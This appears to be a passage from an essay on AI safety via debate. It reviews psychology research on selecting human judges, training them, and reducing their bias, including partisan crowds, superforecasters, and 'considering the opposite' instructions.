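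Copies of one model with assigned beliefs may be a poor guide to how like-minded people behave. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola had people answer politically charged factual questions before and after seeing estimates from others in their own party. Each party's answers became more accurate and closer to the other party's. Participants saw only numbers, not arguments, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they reached a verdict by persuading each other.

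For now, the safest approach seems to be collecting independent verdicts from people with different prior beliefs and counting them before the judges discuss the debate. This also records disagreement that discussion can erase.

### Choosing and training judges

Some people may be better judges than others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* takes the Good Judgment Project as a model. The best amateur forecasters in that study, known as superforecasters, beat many professionals and stayed accurate for years. They seemed less prone to cognitive biases, and their success could be traced to particular habits of thought. Their forecasts improved with practice, and improved further when they worked in teams. Irving and Askell hope a similar programme could find or train "superjudges" for debates.

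Judges selected for their accuracy need a second round of testing because a high score can come from luck. Suppose 500 people each judge 20 debates, and each person has a 60 percent chance of being right on any debate. About eight will score at least 17 out of 20 by luck alone. On the next 20 debates, those eight will average about 12, like everyone else. The superforecasters' accuracy did not drop this way, which is the best evidence that their skill was real.

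Judging skill may also vary. The two researchers had a perfect record over 36 debates. Judges of average accuracy in the experiment by Michael and colleagues would match that only about one time in 500, though the record may reflect practice instead of talent.

Selecting judges is harder when nobody knows the right answers. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time, or experts. Each comparison can introduce bias. If eight out of ten judges share a prejudice, selecting for agreement will remove the two who don't share it. Selecting for subject expertise doesn't solve the problem, since expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the students who knew most about politics were also among the most biased readers of political arguments.

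It is also uncertain whether forecasting skill would carry over to judging arguments. Both tasks involve starting from a base rate, changing one's mind by the right amount and admitting uncertainty. But a forecaster eventually learns what happened and can correct bad habits, while a judge of contested questions may never find out which verdicts were wrong. A judge must also avoid being misled, since one debater in a typical experiment argues for a false answer. Forecasting events doesn't require this, so a person who is excellent at estimating the chance of an election result could still believe an invented citation.

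Irving and Askell separate skill at judging arguments from knowledge of a subject. This skill might transfer from one field to another, even though expertise often doesn't. An experimenter could test this by choosing the best judges of debates about fiction and comparing them with randomly chosen judges on debates about medicine. If the judges picked for skill did no better than the random ones, there would be little reason to trust them on questions whose answers can't be checked.

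### Telling judges to correct for bias

Asking judges to be fair, the easiest remedy, seems to achieve very little. Taber and Lodge's students were biased despite instructions to be as objective as possible, and a warning about hindsight made no significant difference to people judging the city that flooded. In Spamann (2024), law students who had prepared one side of a case made predictions about the outcome that favoured that side. Some had first read a reminder that they had been acting as advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

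More experience with a case doesn't seem to remove this bias either. Spamann cites a 2012 study by Eigen and Listokin in which law students still favoured their assigned side at the end of a practice court competition, after a median of more than 30 hours of work. The 2025 article *The Adversarial Bias* argues that playing an adversarial role distorts how lawyers interpret evidence as well as what they conclude from it. These findings are about advocates, and debate judges aren't assigned a side. But the findings are still a good reason not to let anyone judge a question they have already argued.

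Explaining self-serving bias to people may only make them see it in others. In experiments described in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), pairs of people played the two parties to a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to settle it. Reading about the bias did not bring their predictions of the court's award closer together. It did make them better at guessing their opponent's prediction, apparently because they expected only their opponent to be biased.

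Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, reducing the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent. This is probably because the task tells people what to do. People who already feel objective see nothing to change when told to be objective, but listing weaknesses requires them to look for new considerations.

In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two instructions for reducing bias, using an earlier experiment on the death penalty. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced bias more than the first.

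That question affects the weight a judge gives to unwelcome evidence. In the odds model, the judge who halved that weight ended at 41 percent instead of 67. But a judge who tries too hard to be fair could give the same argument a weight of 1.5 and end at 85 percent, erring in the other direction. The instruction doesn't specify how much to correct, and a judge who was already unbiased can only get worse by correcting.

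Considering the opposite also requires judges to think of the opposite case themselves. In a debate, the opponent has already written it, so telling judges to think of counterarguments may add little. Judges can still examine one side's arguments more harshly than the other's, which the question from the 1984 experiment is meant to address. No one seems to have published a test of that question on people judging debates between AI systems. An experimenter could make it concrete by having a language model rewrite an argument the judge rejected so that the same kind of evidence supports the other side. If the judge accepts the rewritten version, the judge would have to say whether the two subjects differ in some relevant way or whether they had been applying two standards.
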